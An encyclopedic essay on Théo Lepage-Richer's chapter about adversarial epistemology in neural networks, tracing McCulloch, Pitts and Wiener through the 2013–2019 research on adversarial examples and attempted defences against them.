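# Théo Lepage-Richer on adversarial examples and the limits of knowledge in neural networks

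## The chapter, its author and its thesis

"Adversariality in Machine Learning Systems: On Neural Networks and the Limits of Knowledge" is a 2021 book chapter by the media scholar Théo Lepage-Richer. It examines neural networks, the computer models behind most present-day artificial intelligence, and an idea of knowledge that Lepage-Richer thinks has accompanied them since the 1940s. Under this idea, which he calls an adversarial epistemology, researchers assume an adversary and produce knowledge by trying to overcome it. He finds it among the scientists who first took up neural networks in the mid-twentieth century and in recent research on "adversarial examples", inputs that someone has altered to cause a network to make errors.

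### The author and the volume

Lepage-Richer came to the subject from the humanities. His University of Toronto Mississauga profile lists a bachelor's degree in cultural studies from McGill University (2013), a master's in the same field from Goldsmiths, University of London (2014), and a doctorate in Modern Culture and Media from Brown University (2023). According to his Brown University profile, his doctoral project covered the history and epistemology of neural networks, from neurophysiology around 1900 through postwar cybernetics to computer science at the end of the twentieth century. The chapter came out two years before he finished the doctorate, so it is an early statement of a longer project.

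After Brown he took up a postdoctoral fellowship at Toronto's Institute of Communication, Culture, Information and Technology, where he turned to studying the environmental politics of computing in Canada. He still held the fellowship on 4 August 2024, according to Lepage-Richer's *New book* (2024), a message to a mailing list for historians of computing and the latest dated notice of his position.

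The chapter is the seventh in *The Cultural Life of Machine Learning* (2021), a collection edited by Jonathan Roberge and Michael Castelle, with contributions from sociologists, historians and scholars of media and communication. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program extracts patterns from data instead of following rules a person has written. Roberge holds a research chair in digital culture at the Institut National de la Recherche Scientifique in Montreal, and Castelle, at the University of Warwick, has degrees in sociology and computer science. They call for an "end-to-end" sociology of machine learning that follows the technology from its historical origins through its technical development to its political effects, and back again.

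The editors, Roberge and Castelle, are reacting against a habit that Shoemaker (2023) describes in *Cultural Gradients and the Sociotechnics of Data*, a review of the volume. Critics of AI tend to start from a harm "downstream" and look "upstream" for its cause. Roberge and Castelle regard this as largely a positivist project, meaning roughly that it trusts technique to settle the matter. The harms then seem to need technical solutions, and the decisions through which people made the technology what it is are overlooked. Lepage-Richer's topic suits the editors' programme well, because engineers have mostly treated adversarial examples as something to repair or defend against, while he places them in a history of ideas about knowledge.

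### Networks, adversarial examples and cybernetics

In *Neural Networks*, Dhaliwal, Lepage-Richer and Suchman (2024) define a neural network as a biologically inspired model that uses weighted, neuron-like units to identify patterns in data. Each unit receives numbers from other units, combines them and passes a number on. The weight on each connection sets how much one unit's output affects the next. For example, a network can take in a photograph as a long list of numbers, one or more for each pixel, and output a label such as "cat".

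The weights come from training. Usually, a programmer shows the network an example whose correct answer is known, measures how far the network's output is from that answer, and has the computer adjust the weights slightly to shrink the difference. The computer repeats this many times. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams described a method of this kind, backpropagation, in 1986, and it remains the basis of the field. The trained network then needs to perform well on inputs it has not met before. For example, CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the many image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of millions of images, are useful only if they also work on pictures from outside the collection.

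The comparison between neural networks and the brain is looser than the name suggests. Dhaliwal and colleagues point out that one can represent the same network as a series of multiplied matrices or as a set diagram, and that researchers had no agreed way to draw one until the 1960s. In 1961, Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early learning network called the perceptron, printed three different diagrams of a single network side by side. This matters a good deal to historians like Lepage-Richer because it means that people chose the brain-like picture, and historians can ask why.

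A neural network that does well on ordinary new pictures may still fail on an adversarial example, which is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model misclassifies it. For instance, a person looking at an altered picture of a turtle still sees a turtle, but the network labels it a rifle. Raley and Rhee (2023), in *Critical AI*, include a turtle misclassified as a rifle in a list of well-known failures of machine learning. The list also includes a Tesla that misidentified the side of a truck as the sky, but this was not an adversarial example because nobody had arranged the truck to deceive the car. In research, the person searching for inputs that will make a model fail is usually a scientist playing the attacker's part, which is why the adversary in Lepage-Richer's formula is an "assumed" one.

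Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is and how people acquire it. Historians of science also use the word more loosely, for a field's working assumptions about what counts as knowing something. In this looser sense, a type of machine can be said to have an epistemology. Researchers may never have written these assumptions down, which leaves the historian something to discover but makes the historian's claims hard to check, because a critic cannot point to a passage where the researchers say otherwise.

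Cybernetics was the postwar study of control and communication in animals and machines. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in a 1948 book. Its practitioners described both organisms and machines as systems that send signals and use the results of their actions to correct what they do next. One practitioner, the psychiatrist and neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, had published a mathematical model of networks of neurons with the logician Walter Pitts in 1943.

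### Four claims and the evidence they need

Only the chapter's abstract and reference list are free to read, so the thesis is given here as the abstract states it. The history behind it comes from the works Lepage-Richer cites and from his later writing.

1. People generally tell the history of neural networks, from experimental model of the mind to powerful machine learning technique, as a story of linear progress.
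2. What in fact connects the early networks with the current ones is a shared adversarial epistemology.
3. This epistemology emerged at the time when cyberneticists first adopted neural networks.
4. Its legacy informs present research in AI, including the growing literature on adversarial examples.

Lepage-Richer also places this within "a larger reformulation of knowledge", so he sees neural networks as one part of a wider change and perhaps not its only source.

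The claim about linear progress is the easiest to test, since it only requires reading the histories that people in the field tell. The standard version, as Dhaliwal and colleagues describe it, begins with McCulloch and Pitts in 1943 and moves to the pattern-recognising machines of the 1950s and early 1960s. Most researchers then gave up on networks for a long time after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critique of perceptrons in 1969. Psychologists and computer scientists revived them in the 1980s, with faster computers. Dhaliwal and colleagues find versions of this story in the textbook *Deep Learning* (2016) and in a much-cited 2015 article by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton. They take its main point to be that every setback came from a shortage of computing power, which time would fix.

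"Linear" doesn't quite describe a story with a gap of more than a decade in the middle, though its direction never changes. The claim is also about insiders. Sociologists had questioned the official account long before 2021, and Lepage-Richer's own references include Mikel Olazaran's 1996 study of the perceptron controversy, which has "official history" in its title. His first claim is therefore sound, but the chapter's originality has to lie in what he replaces the progress story with.

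The shared epistemology first needs a definition narrow enough that some research could fail to meet it. All science runs into obstacles, so if every obstacle counts as an adversary, the thesis applies to chemistry as much as to neural networks and explains nothing specific about either. A useful definition would require that researchers assume an opponent in advance and that this assumption shapes what they count as a result. One would then have to find both at the start and end of the history and, ideally, in between.

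The difficulty lies in the period between McCulloch and recent research. The chapter's reference list includes eleven works that McCulloch wrote alone or with others, and seven papers on adversarial examples and defences against them, all from 2014 or later. It also includes five works from the 1980s debate over neural networks, among them the backpropagation paper, which deal with learning, representation and what networks can compute. None of these five has an adversary in its title. Titles are weak evidence, and the chapter may make good use of these papers. But if the 1980s revival did without an adversary, then the idea disappeared after McCulloch and later returned, which needs a different explanation from an idea being passed down continuously.

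Dating the epistemology to the arrival of the cyberneticists requires comparing texts from before and after. In the abstract, Lepage-Richer uses the verb "coincides", which makes a claim about timing and leaves open whether cybernetics caused the change. Warlike language about inquiry is older, as an example from his own later research, in Dhaliwal and colleagues, shows. Santiago Ramón y Cajal, the Spanish histologist who argued in 1888 that the brain consists of separate cells, wrote in 1910 about disease in Spain's colony on the Gulf of Guinea. He wanted brigades of scientists to search for pathogens there much as soldiers searched for "hidden enemies". This plan for colonial medicine had little to do with how brains or machines know things, so it does not refute the dating. But it does mean that evidence for the dating must show that the cyberneticists used the idea of an enemy to explain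 knowledge itself, not just that they wrote about enemies.

The claim about legacy needs the most evidence. To show influence, a historian would want to connect the cyberneticists to the people who work on adversarial examples through citations, teachers and students, or the institutions that funded the research. Without such a connection, the resemblance could have a simpler explanation. Anyone testing whether a network can be fooled has a practical reason to imagine someone trying to fool it, and would have had that reason without Wiener's work. But "informs" is a vague verb, and Lepage-Richer may mean only that today's researchers work with assumptions that are older than they realise. A close likeness between the two bodies of writing, together with some account of how the assumptions survived, might be enough to support that claim.

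### Reception and a later retelling

Scholars in a field they call critical AI read the collection. Raley and Rhee, introducing a special issue of the journal *American Literature* on that field, cite the volume as a sign that humanities scholars had begun to engage with machine learning in technical detail. They cite the editors' introduction and a chapter on governance, but not Lepage-Richer's chapter. They do include the history of neural networks among the things a critic of AI needs to know. Shoemaker's review appeared in the same issue.

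Lepage-Richer himself gives a more telling response to the thesis in "Neural Media", his chapter of the 2024 book with Ranjodh Singh Dhaliwal and Lucy Suchman, where he retells the history with a different emphasis. He discusses Ramón y Cajal's nerve cells, McCulloch's work in wartime psychiatry, and Hinton's networks in Canada from the 1980s. He now writes that these episodes share "a sustained experimental commitment" that involved managing and disciplining human bodies while devaluing the practical knowledge people held. The adversarial epistemology plays no part in this account, and he does not cite the 2021 chapter.

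The Canadian episode is a useful comparison with the earlier argument because it covers the decade for which that argument offers the least evidence. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding AI in 1982 through fellows who stayed at their own universities and collaborated at a distance. Hinton, whom it brought to Toronto, was looking for ways to get the most out of a network of simple units. Lepage-Richer sees the same problem in both cases, how to organise scattered and limited resources, and connects it with a government hope that AI would reduce the civil service's reliance on skilled staff. Whether or not the parallel is convincing, the main problem in this episode is coordination, and nobody involved has to assume an opponent.

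In *Neural Networks*, a review of the 2024 book for the arts and science organisation Leonardo, Maddox-Harle (2024) called the book "rather disappointing", chiefly because its title had led him to expect something other than cultural history. He also judged its contents only obliquely relevant to current issues with neural networks. His criticism concerns the book's usefulness and does not dispute its history. The change of unifying theme between 2021 and 2024 bears more directly on the thesis. It need not be a retraction, since early and late networks can have several things in common, but it makes it harder to treat the adversary as the one thing that unites their history.

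## McCulloch, Wiener and the enemy in early cybernetics

The abstract names two cyberneticists, Warren McCulloch and Norbert Wiener, so the adversarial epistemology should be visible in their writing. McCulloch wanted to explain how a brain can know anything, a problem that involved no enemy, while Wiener came to cybernetics through the wartime problem of hitting enemy aircraft from the ground.

### The network of 1943

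McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, treated a neuron as a unit that either fires or stays silent at any moment. It fires if the number of excitatory inputs that were active one step earlier reaches its threshold. A single active inhibitory input keeps it silent whatever the other inputs do. McCulloch and Pitts also assumed that the wiring never changes. Their network therefore doesn't learn from data as a modern one does, although they showed that loops of fixed connections could imitate connections that change.

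For example, take a unit with two excitatory inputs, each counting as 1 when active and 0 when silent. The unit fires if their sum reaches the threshold. (In one proof, McCulloch and Pitts require the sum to exceed the threshold, which is just a different way of counting.)

| First input | Second input | Sum | Threshold 2 (AND) | Threshold 1 (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | silent | silent |
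| 1 | 0 | 1 | silent | fires |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | silent | fires |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | fires | fires |

With a threshold of 2, the unit fires only when both inputs are active. With a threshold of 1, it fires when at least one is. McCulloch and Pitts added a unit for "the first but not the second". They showed how to combine these units into a network for any statement that joins simpler ones with "and", "or" and "not", provided the whole statement is false when all its parts are. They could also calculate what a given network would do. Abraham notes in *(Physio)logical Circuits* (2002) that historians and scientists often call the paper a landmark of cybernetics.

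### What a brain cannot recover

Suppose the OR unit fires. Three rows of the table fit, since the first input, the second or both may have been active. Anyone who knows the inputs can predict the output with certainty, but nobody can tell from the firing alone which inputs were active. McCulloch and Pitts make the same point about whole networks. A network's state at one moment determines its next state, but its "or" relations prevent anyone from fully working out its previous state.

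The AND unit has the same problem when it is silent, since three of the four rows give that output. Any unit that turns four possible inputs into two possible outputs must lose information, so a different threshold wouldn't help.

Loops add uncertainty about time. If a neuron's output returns to it as an input, and one active input is enough to make it fire, a single signal will keep it firing indefinitely. Its activity then shows that a signal arrived but not when. McCulloch and Pitts conclude that our knowledge of the world is "incomplete as to space and indefinite as to time". They call this ignorance the counterpart of the abstraction that makes knowledge useful. The OR unit illustrates the connection, because it can treat two inputs as the same kind of thing only by discarding the difference between them.

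McCulloch and Pitts also give an example in which this leads to error without any deliberate deception. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels hot, but if it stays there, it feels cold. They designed a small network that reproduces this. Its "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor was active one step earlier, or if the cold receptor was active three steps earlier but not two steps earlier. The rest of the brain can't tell from this neuron alone whether the skin touched something warm or briefly touched something cold.

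This is awkward for an adversarial reading of the paper. The nearest thing to an enemy in it is the malingerer, a patient who fakes an illness. McCulloch and Pitts say that psychiatrists find it hard to tell him from the hysteric and the organically ill. They explain that many different networks could produce the same behaviour, so a doctor who sees only the behaviour can't be sure which network produced it. Their argument doesn't depend on whether the patient means to deceive.

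### Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor

In September 1940, with German aircraft bombing Britain, Wiener offered his services to Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research. An anti-aircraft shell took up to 20 seconds to reach its target's height, and by then the aircraft could be two miles further on, according to Malapi-Nelson's *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (2015). Gunners already had mechanical predictors, which calculated where to aim from soldiers' estimates of the target's speed, its height and the wind. They worked reasonably well against heavy bombers on slow, fairly straight courses, but much less well against fighters, which could swerve.

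The historian of science Peter Galison described Wiener's alternative in a 1994 article that Lepage-Richer cites, and again in an interview, Najafi and Galison (2003), *The Ontology of the Enemy*. Radar would follow the aircraft, and Wiener's machine would compute a statistical description of the aircraft's movements over the last several tens of seconds and use it to estimate where the aircraft would be when the shell arrived. The machine started each run with no data and built a model of that pilot on that flight. Wiener found that data from one pilot were not much use for predicting another.

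Wiener treated pilot and aircraft together as a "black box", a wartime engineering term for a device known only by what goes in and what comes out. If the aircraft rocked from side to side every two seconds, the cause might be the pilot's handling, a design flaw or a gusting wind, but for aiming it didn't matter which. More specifically, he treated pilot and aircraft as a servomechanism, a self-correcting device such as a thermostat.

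The predictor failed as a weapon. Wiener never got it to work more than a couple of seconds ahead. But the officials who saw it found even that uncanny, because the machine seemed to anticipate what a person intended to do. Wiener himself was so astonished that he thought the idea deserved a new science.

As Galison tells it, the enemy then became the model for understanding everyone else. Wiener first applied the same analysis to the gunner, whose delays and habits one could also measure from outside. He then argued that all intention is just self-correcting movement towards a goal. In 1944, the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring gave him a list of 14 psychological properties to reduce in the same way. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that such a definition of purpose rules nothing out, and asked why it would not cover a brick that falls from a building and kills a passer-by.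 Wiener and a colleague replied that one of Taylor's odder cases, a weighted roulette wheel, was purposeful, though they distinguished it from active devices such as guided missiles. Galison sees a general pattern in which people form a picture of their enemy and come to see themselves in it. In his account, nature is also an opponent, one that hides its rules but can't change them.

This history is the best evidence for Lepage-Richer's dating, since it puts an actual adversary at the start of cybernetics. The ideas could then have spread through the thousands of engineers and scientists who came out of the war with experience of black boxes and feedback. But these people shared a habit of describing things from outside, which doesn't require an opponent. Galison's own example is the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who used feedback to understand societies rather than to fight an enemy. Galison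 also doesn't argue that the war was the only possible origin of these ideas.

The mathematics didn't begin with an enemy either. Malapi-Nelson connects the predictor with Wiener's earlier work on Brownian motion, the random jostling of small particles, while Galison traces its methods to Wiener's studies of servomechanisms. The predictor extrapolated from the way a pilot had been flying, so it depended on his continuing in much the same way. A pilot who had guessed how it worked could have flown steadily for half a minute and then turned, and nothing in Galison's description suggests that the machine could have allowed for this.

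### Two kinds of devil

Wiener called an opponent who changes tactics when found out a Manichaean devil. In his popular book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), he describes the scientist as playing a game against "the arch enemy, disorganization", and asks whether this enemy is a Manichaean devil or an Augustinian one. The Manichaeans, followers of an ancient religion, believed that good and evil are two opposed powers, while St Augustine saw evil as only the absence or incompleteness of good.

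In Wiener's version, the Manichaean devil wants to win and will use any trick. He keeps his policy secret, changes it if his opponent begins to discover it, and bluffs like a poker player. The Augustinian devil has no power of its own. Uncovering it may take all our resources, but once we have, it won't change its policy just to confuse us again.

Wiener had no doubt that science faces the Augustinian kind. He quotes Einstein's remark that God is subtle but not mean, and takes it as a serious statement about scientific method. On his reading, nature is hard to decode, but it doesn't change to make decoding harder. A scientist should therefore work differently from a chess player, who can lose a game through one mistake and so depends on his worst moments. A physicist can depend on his best moments because he can repeat an experiment as often as necessary without nature adapting to him.

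Wiener rejects planning for a malicious nature as a precaution, because guarding against tricks that nobody will play takes effort away from research. He thinks that a good scientist has to be naive, even deliberately so, and that training as a detective or a soldier tends to make people unsuited to the work. He blames the "detective-mindedness" of scientific administrators for how barren much of the science of his day was. He allows for two exceptions in living nature, both from medicine, which was McCulloch's field. Germs mutate as if to undo our progress against them, and hysterical patients may perform for an audience, often unconsciously.

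How far this supports Lepage-Richer depends on what counts as an adversary. Wiener offers strong support if the word covers anything that resists being known, because he describes science as a contest with an enemy in which the scientist wins knowledge. But that sense covers all of science, and Wiener's main examples come from physics. If an adversary has to be someone who responds to what we do, Wiener's view counts against Lepage-Richer, since Wiener believes that scientists who assume such an opponent do worse science.

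The narrower sense also suits much of the recent research, which draws on computer security, where attackers adapt to defences. This research replaces the Augustinian devil faced by Wiener's scientist with the Manichaean one. The change might not have surprised Wiener, who thought the Augustinian position hard to maintain and liable to collapse into a "covert Manichaeanism" under slight pressure. I think a history of machine learning about that collapse would make a better argument than one about a shared epistemology. It would, however, conflict with the abstract's description of an idea that persisted, because it would show the idea changing.

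### The "evils of knowledge"

The abstract says McCulloch and Wiener were concerned with "the evils of knowledge" but doesn't explain the phrase, so readers have to reconstruct its meaning from the works the chapter cites.

The word "evil" comes most obviously from Wiener. He believed that modern physics had found an element of chance in the universe itself, an incompleteness that he says one may call evil in Augustine's negative sense. McCulloch and Pitts also write about incompleteness, but in 1943 they call it "ignorance". McCulloch continued to treat knowledge as a problem for the laboratory, and said in a 1960 lecture, *What Is a Number, That a Man May Know It*, that his interest had always been "to reduce epistemology to an experimental science". On the most plausible reconstruction, then, the evils of knowledge are gaps that every knower has to live with, such as a cause that a brain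 can't recover or a message that noise has damaged.

Wiener, however, places the gap in knowledge in the world, which he considers partly random, whereas McCulloch and Pitts place it in the knower. They find it even in a network whose every step follows necessarily from the one before. Wiener comes closest to their view when he calls the Augustinian devil "the measure of our own weakness".

Wiener also differs from McCulloch and Pitts over whether effort can close the gap in knowledge. Wiener's devil loses its power, on a given point at least, once a scientist has found it out. But no amount of effort can recover the lost input from the firing of an OR unit. McCulloch and Pitts claim that working out the brain's wiring would make the philosophers' unknowable "thing in itself" knowable, yet they add that even someone who knew the whole network could not deduce its past from its present. Because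 some of its limits cannot be overcome, the 1943 paper fits the chapter's subtitle, "On Neural Networks and the Limits of Knowledge", better than it fits the abstract's description of knowledge as the product of efforts to overcome an adversary.

### McCulloch among his patients

In his 2024 chapter "Neural Media", Lepage-Richer returns to McCulloch and gives him a different background. McCulloch started work at Bellevue Hospital in New York in 1928, and in his first experiments there he cut into cats' brains to study the effects of injury. At Yale, from 1934, he and the physiologist Joannes Dusser de Barenne applied strychnine, a poison that stimulates nerve cells, to one region of a monkey's brain and recorded the electrical changes in others to map which regions were connected. McCulloch then moved to the Illinois Neuropsychiatric Institute, where researchers and psychiatric patients shared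 a building, and met Walter Pitts there, a self-taught teenage runaway with a gift for logic.

Lepage-Richer is most interested in what McCulloch did after the 1943 paper. By the early 1940s, about half of American psychiatric institutions were using electroshock therapy, with little theory to explain it. McCulloch thought his account of the brain as a system of signals might explain it. With a 1944 grant from the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, he ran a trial in which 25 patients with schizophrenia received shocks three times a week. After a year, some had improved and others hadn't. McCulloch proposed that those who improved had a faulty neural system, while the others had a different disease, a faulty metabolism, for which he recommended insulin or carbon dioxide. The distinction turned out to be wrong. Lepage-Richer objects that McCulloch was defining illnesses by the treatments they responded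 to, and that his model gave doctors a rationale for violent interventions in patients' brains.

The 1943 paper partly supports this. McCulloch and Pitts tell psychiatrists that "for prognosis, history is never necessary", because the present state of a network determines what it will do next. A doctor who accepted this would have less reason to ask patients about their lives. So the asymmetry that limits what a brain can know about its past also makes the patient's past seem unnecessary, and this is perhaps the closest connection between Lepage-Richer's two chapters.

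But he overstates the case when he writes that McCulloch and Pitts saw their model primarily as an objective lens to "diagnose [...] the organically diseased". In the original, those words come from a remark about how difficult such diagnosis is, which McCulloch and Pitts offer as support for the limits they place on knowledge. They did want to explain mental illness through neurophysiology, and say so elsewhere on the same page.

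The 2024 chapter mostly adds to the earlier thesis about McCulloch. The thesis concerns what he believed about knowledge, while the chapter concerns what he did to animals and patients, so both accounts could be true. The work they describe even had a common sponsor, since the Macy Foundation also paid for the postwar conferences on cybernetics, which McCulloch chaired. The two accounts are hard to merge by treating mental illness as the adversary, because Lepage-Richer describes the patients' brains as departures from an ideal network, which is a different idea.

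The later chapter does revise the earlier one's account of origins. The earlier chapter's abstract starts with the cyberneticists, but "Neural Media" traces the commitment to experimenting on bodies back to Ramón y Cajal's work in the nineteenth century and McCulloch's before the war, and mentions Wiener only in passing. If the practices that shaped neural networks are that much older than cybernetics, the 2021 argument needs to justify giving Wiener's enemy pilot a larger part in the networks' history than McCulloch's patients.

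## Adversarial examples and the attempts to repair them, 2013–2019

The seven papers on adversarial examples in the chapter's reference list date from December 2013 to February 2019. In them, researchers find a failure in neural networks, explain it, propose repairs, and then discover that many of the repairs don't work. If Lepage-Richer is right about an adversarial epistemology, the opponent in these papers must affect what the researchers count as a result, and not just serve as a figure of speech.

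### The search for a smallest change

The first of the seven is "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", by Christian Szegedy and six colleagues. They took a picture that a trained network classified correctly and had a computer look for the smallest change that would alter the label. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, write the problem as

minimise ‖r‖ subject to N(x + r) ≠ N(x)

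Here x is the picture as a list of pixel values, r is the list of changes to those values, ‖r‖ is the overall size of the changes, and N(x) is the label the network gives x. Trying every possible r would take far too long, so Szegedy and colleagues picked a wrong label and used an optimisation algorithm that balanced keeping r small against bringing the network's output close to that label.

The search reliably found adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports that on ImageNet the altered pictures looked identical to the originals. An example made for one network also often fooled another with a different design or different training pictures. This counted against the simplest explanation, that each network has its own accidental quirks. It also meant that an attacker could build examples on their own network and use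 them against one they had never seen.

Szegedy and colleagues also tested a common way of interpreting single units deep inside a network, which was to collect the pictures that made a unit most active and ask what they had in common. They did the same for random mixtures of units, and the resulting sets of pictures looked just as meaningful. The network therefore seems to represent things through the joint activity of many units. In the 1943 network of McCulloch and Pitts, by contrast, the firing of each unit stood for a definite statement. The finding matters for opacity, the difficulty of explaining a trained network's output, because it undermines the obvious method of reading a network one unit at a time.

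Goodfellow and colleagues omit the second finding when they list the properties most relevant to their own work. They take up the misclassified pictures, for which researchers can measure an error rate and try to reduce it. This fits Lepage-Richer's argument rather well, since the finding that looked repairable became a research programme.

### A linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues wrote of "intrinsic blind spots" in neural networks. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear. They described the cause as having been "a mystery" until then. The usual guess had been that the networks are too nonlinear, so that their outputs behave erratically between the training examples.

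A linear unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Nudging inputs with positive weights up and those with negative weights down raises the total. If the unit has n inputs, the weights have an average magnitude of m and each nudge has size ε, the total rises by ε × m × n.

For example, with 1,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.1 and an ε of 0.01, each nudge adds 0.001 on average, so together they shift the unit's output by 1. With 100,000 inputs, nudges of the same size would shift it by 100. Random nudges would mostly cancel out. If all 1,000 weights were either 0.1 or −0.1, random nudges of 0.01 would typically shift the output by only about 0.03. A picture has many pixels, so changes too small to see can add up to a different label if someone chooses their directions.

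Deep networks aren't linear, but their designers keep them close to linear because that makes them easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated a network as if it were linear in the neighbourhood of a given picture. This gave them a formula that they called the fast gradient sign method:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

J is the cost, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. It depends on the network's weights θ, the picture x and the correct label y. For each pixel, the gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction of change that would increase the cost, and how steeply. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel changes by the same amount, ε, in the direction that would increase the cost.

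Backpropagation computes this gradient, so the attack closely resembles a training step, except that it adjusts the picture to raise the cost instead of adjusting the weights to lower it.

Goodfellow and colleagues illustrated the method with a photograph of a panda. They set ε to 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in brightness that an 8-bit image can record. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but the network labels it a gibbon. The blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* also uses this example.

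Most of their measurements come from a simpler task, recognizing handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an ε of 0.25, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A shallow linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of them, so depth could not be the cause. An ε of 0.25 visibly changes the images, but Goodfellow and colleagues defended it on the grounds that each pixel is essentially either ink or no ink and that people can still read the digits easily.

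### Failure as training data

Szegedy and colleagues had already tried training on adversarial examples, but their search was too slow to do this on a large scale. The new formula needed only one gradient for each picture. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on a cost that gave equal weight to the ordinary picture and its adversarial version:

½ J(θ, x, y) + ½ J(θ, x_adv, y)

The label y stays the same in both terms because the altered digit is still, say, a 7. The gradient changes as the weights change during training, so the computer keeps producing new adversarial examples against the current version of the network.

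Adversarial training reduced the error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also reduced the error rate on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network later averaged about 0.78%. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an adversarial digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues also trained networks on digits with random noise of the same maximum size. The error rate on adversarial digits was still 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. The improvement came from computing the worst disturbance for the network at that point in training, not just from disturbing the data, so in this case the assumption of an opponent did affect the result.

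They write that the algorithms have built "a Potemkin village", a façade that looks convincing only from the front, but they also call the failure a flaw and regard knowledge of it as "an opportunity to fix it". Adversarial training then uses the flaw to generate useful examples. It also seemed to make the network slightly less opaque, since they judged the trained network's weights to be more localised and easier to interpret.

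They also had a theoretical reason for optimism in a theorem that Kurt Hornik and two colleagues published in 1989, which Lepage-Richer also cites. It shows that a network with enough units in a hidden layer can represent any function to any desired accuracy. A network that resists small perturbations must therefore be possible, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that any method of training will find it. At the end of their paper, Goodfellow and colleagues admit that one might conclude the families of models then in use were "intrinsically flawed", because ease of training had made them easy to mislead.

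One of their experiments suggests a different response. An RBF network, an older design whose units react only to inputs close to a stored pattern, got 55.4% of the adversarial digits wrong, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was just 1.2%. Because the low confidence gives a warning, this approach comes closer to marking a limit of the network's knowledge than to removing it. Goodfellow and colleagues explored it further, but the models they built with enough of this behaviour to resist perturbation were hard to train.

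"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" presents the opponent as one interpretation of adversarial training among several. The training can be seen as "learning to play an adversarial game", but also as minimising an upper bound on the expected cost under random noise, or as a form of active learning, in which a model requests labels for new points. The equations are the same in each case, so the mathematics doesn't require an opponent.

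### Repairs that did not hold

In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) first tried to clean the pictures before the network classified them. They trained an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input, to turn adversarial digits back into the originals. For one small network, this cut the error rate on adversarial digits from 99.9% to 2.3%.

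Then they treated the autoencoder and the classifier as a single network and attacked the combination. The autoencoder had protected the classifier against the old adversarial examples, but new ones fooled the combined network with even smaller perturbations. The average distortion, a measure of how much the pixels change, fell from 0.084 to 0.049.

Gu and Rigazio concluded that adversarial examples are an "unavoidable and intrinsic property of any feed-forward architecture", meaning any network in which signals travel only from input to output. An attacker can run backpropagation through any cleaning step a designer adds, as well as through the network itself. Their conclusion is the clearest statement in the early papers that no complete repair exists.

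Since enough noise will always fool a network, Gu and Rigazio then redefined a solution as making the smallest successful perturbation more noticeable. They trained a Deep Contractive Network, with a penalty for letting small changes in one layer cause large changes in the next. The attack still succeeded every time, but for the same small network the average distortion needed rose from 0.084 to 0.107, while the error rate on ordinary digits rose from 1.8% to 2.3%. Of the repairs in this series, this one best fits Lepage-Richer's description, because Gu and Rigazio accept a limit in principle and then turn it into a number to improve.

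Huang and colleagues, at the University of Alberta, built the opponent into the definition of learning. They trained a network g to solve

min over g of Σᵢ max over ‖rᵢ‖ ≤ c of ℓ(g(xᵢ + rᵢ), yᵢ)

For each training picture xᵢ, an imagined adversary picks the perturbation rᵢ, of size at most c, that maximizes the loss ℓ. Training then adjusts the network to minimize the sum of these worst-case losses. In practice, the researchers could only approximate the worst-case perturbations.

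The gain over earlier work was modest. Under their strongest attack on MNIST, an ordinarily trained network got 7.4% of digits right, a network trained by Goodfellow's method got 83.6%, and theirs got 86.2%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the corresponding figures were 73.4% for Goodfellow's method and 75.0% for theirs. The formulation matters more than the scores for Lepage-Richer's purposes. Under this definition, a network learns by doing as well as possible against an assumed adversary, and his abstract uses very nearly the same wording.

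*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) criticised the evidence for such defences because researchers usually measured robustness with the same algorithm they had used to produce the adversarial examples for training. A network could therefore learn to resist that algorithm and remain just as vulnerable to others. The paper cited the result of Goodfellow and colleagues as an example.

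Six months later, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, showed how serious this was. They applied adversarial training to ImageNet using single-step attacks, which compute the gradient once. They then tested the network on both single-step attacks and iterative ones, which take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time. The table gives the percentage of pictures classified correctly when each colour value could change by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

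| Training | Unaltered pictures | Single-step attack | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.4% | 29.5% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial | 77.6% | 73.9% | 1.5% |

The repair looks nearly complete against the kind of attack used in training, but it does almost nothing against the stronger attack. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples and saw no benefit, though they thought much larger networks might benefit.

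They also found, more oddly, that a network trained and tested with the fast gradient sign method sometimes did better on the adversarial pictures than on the unaltered ones. The method's formula uses the correct label y, and the network had learned to detect traces of that label in the perturbation. They called this "label leaking". The network had learned the habits of its simulated opponent, rather as Wiener's predictor learned those of a particular pilot, and this helped little against opponents with other habits.

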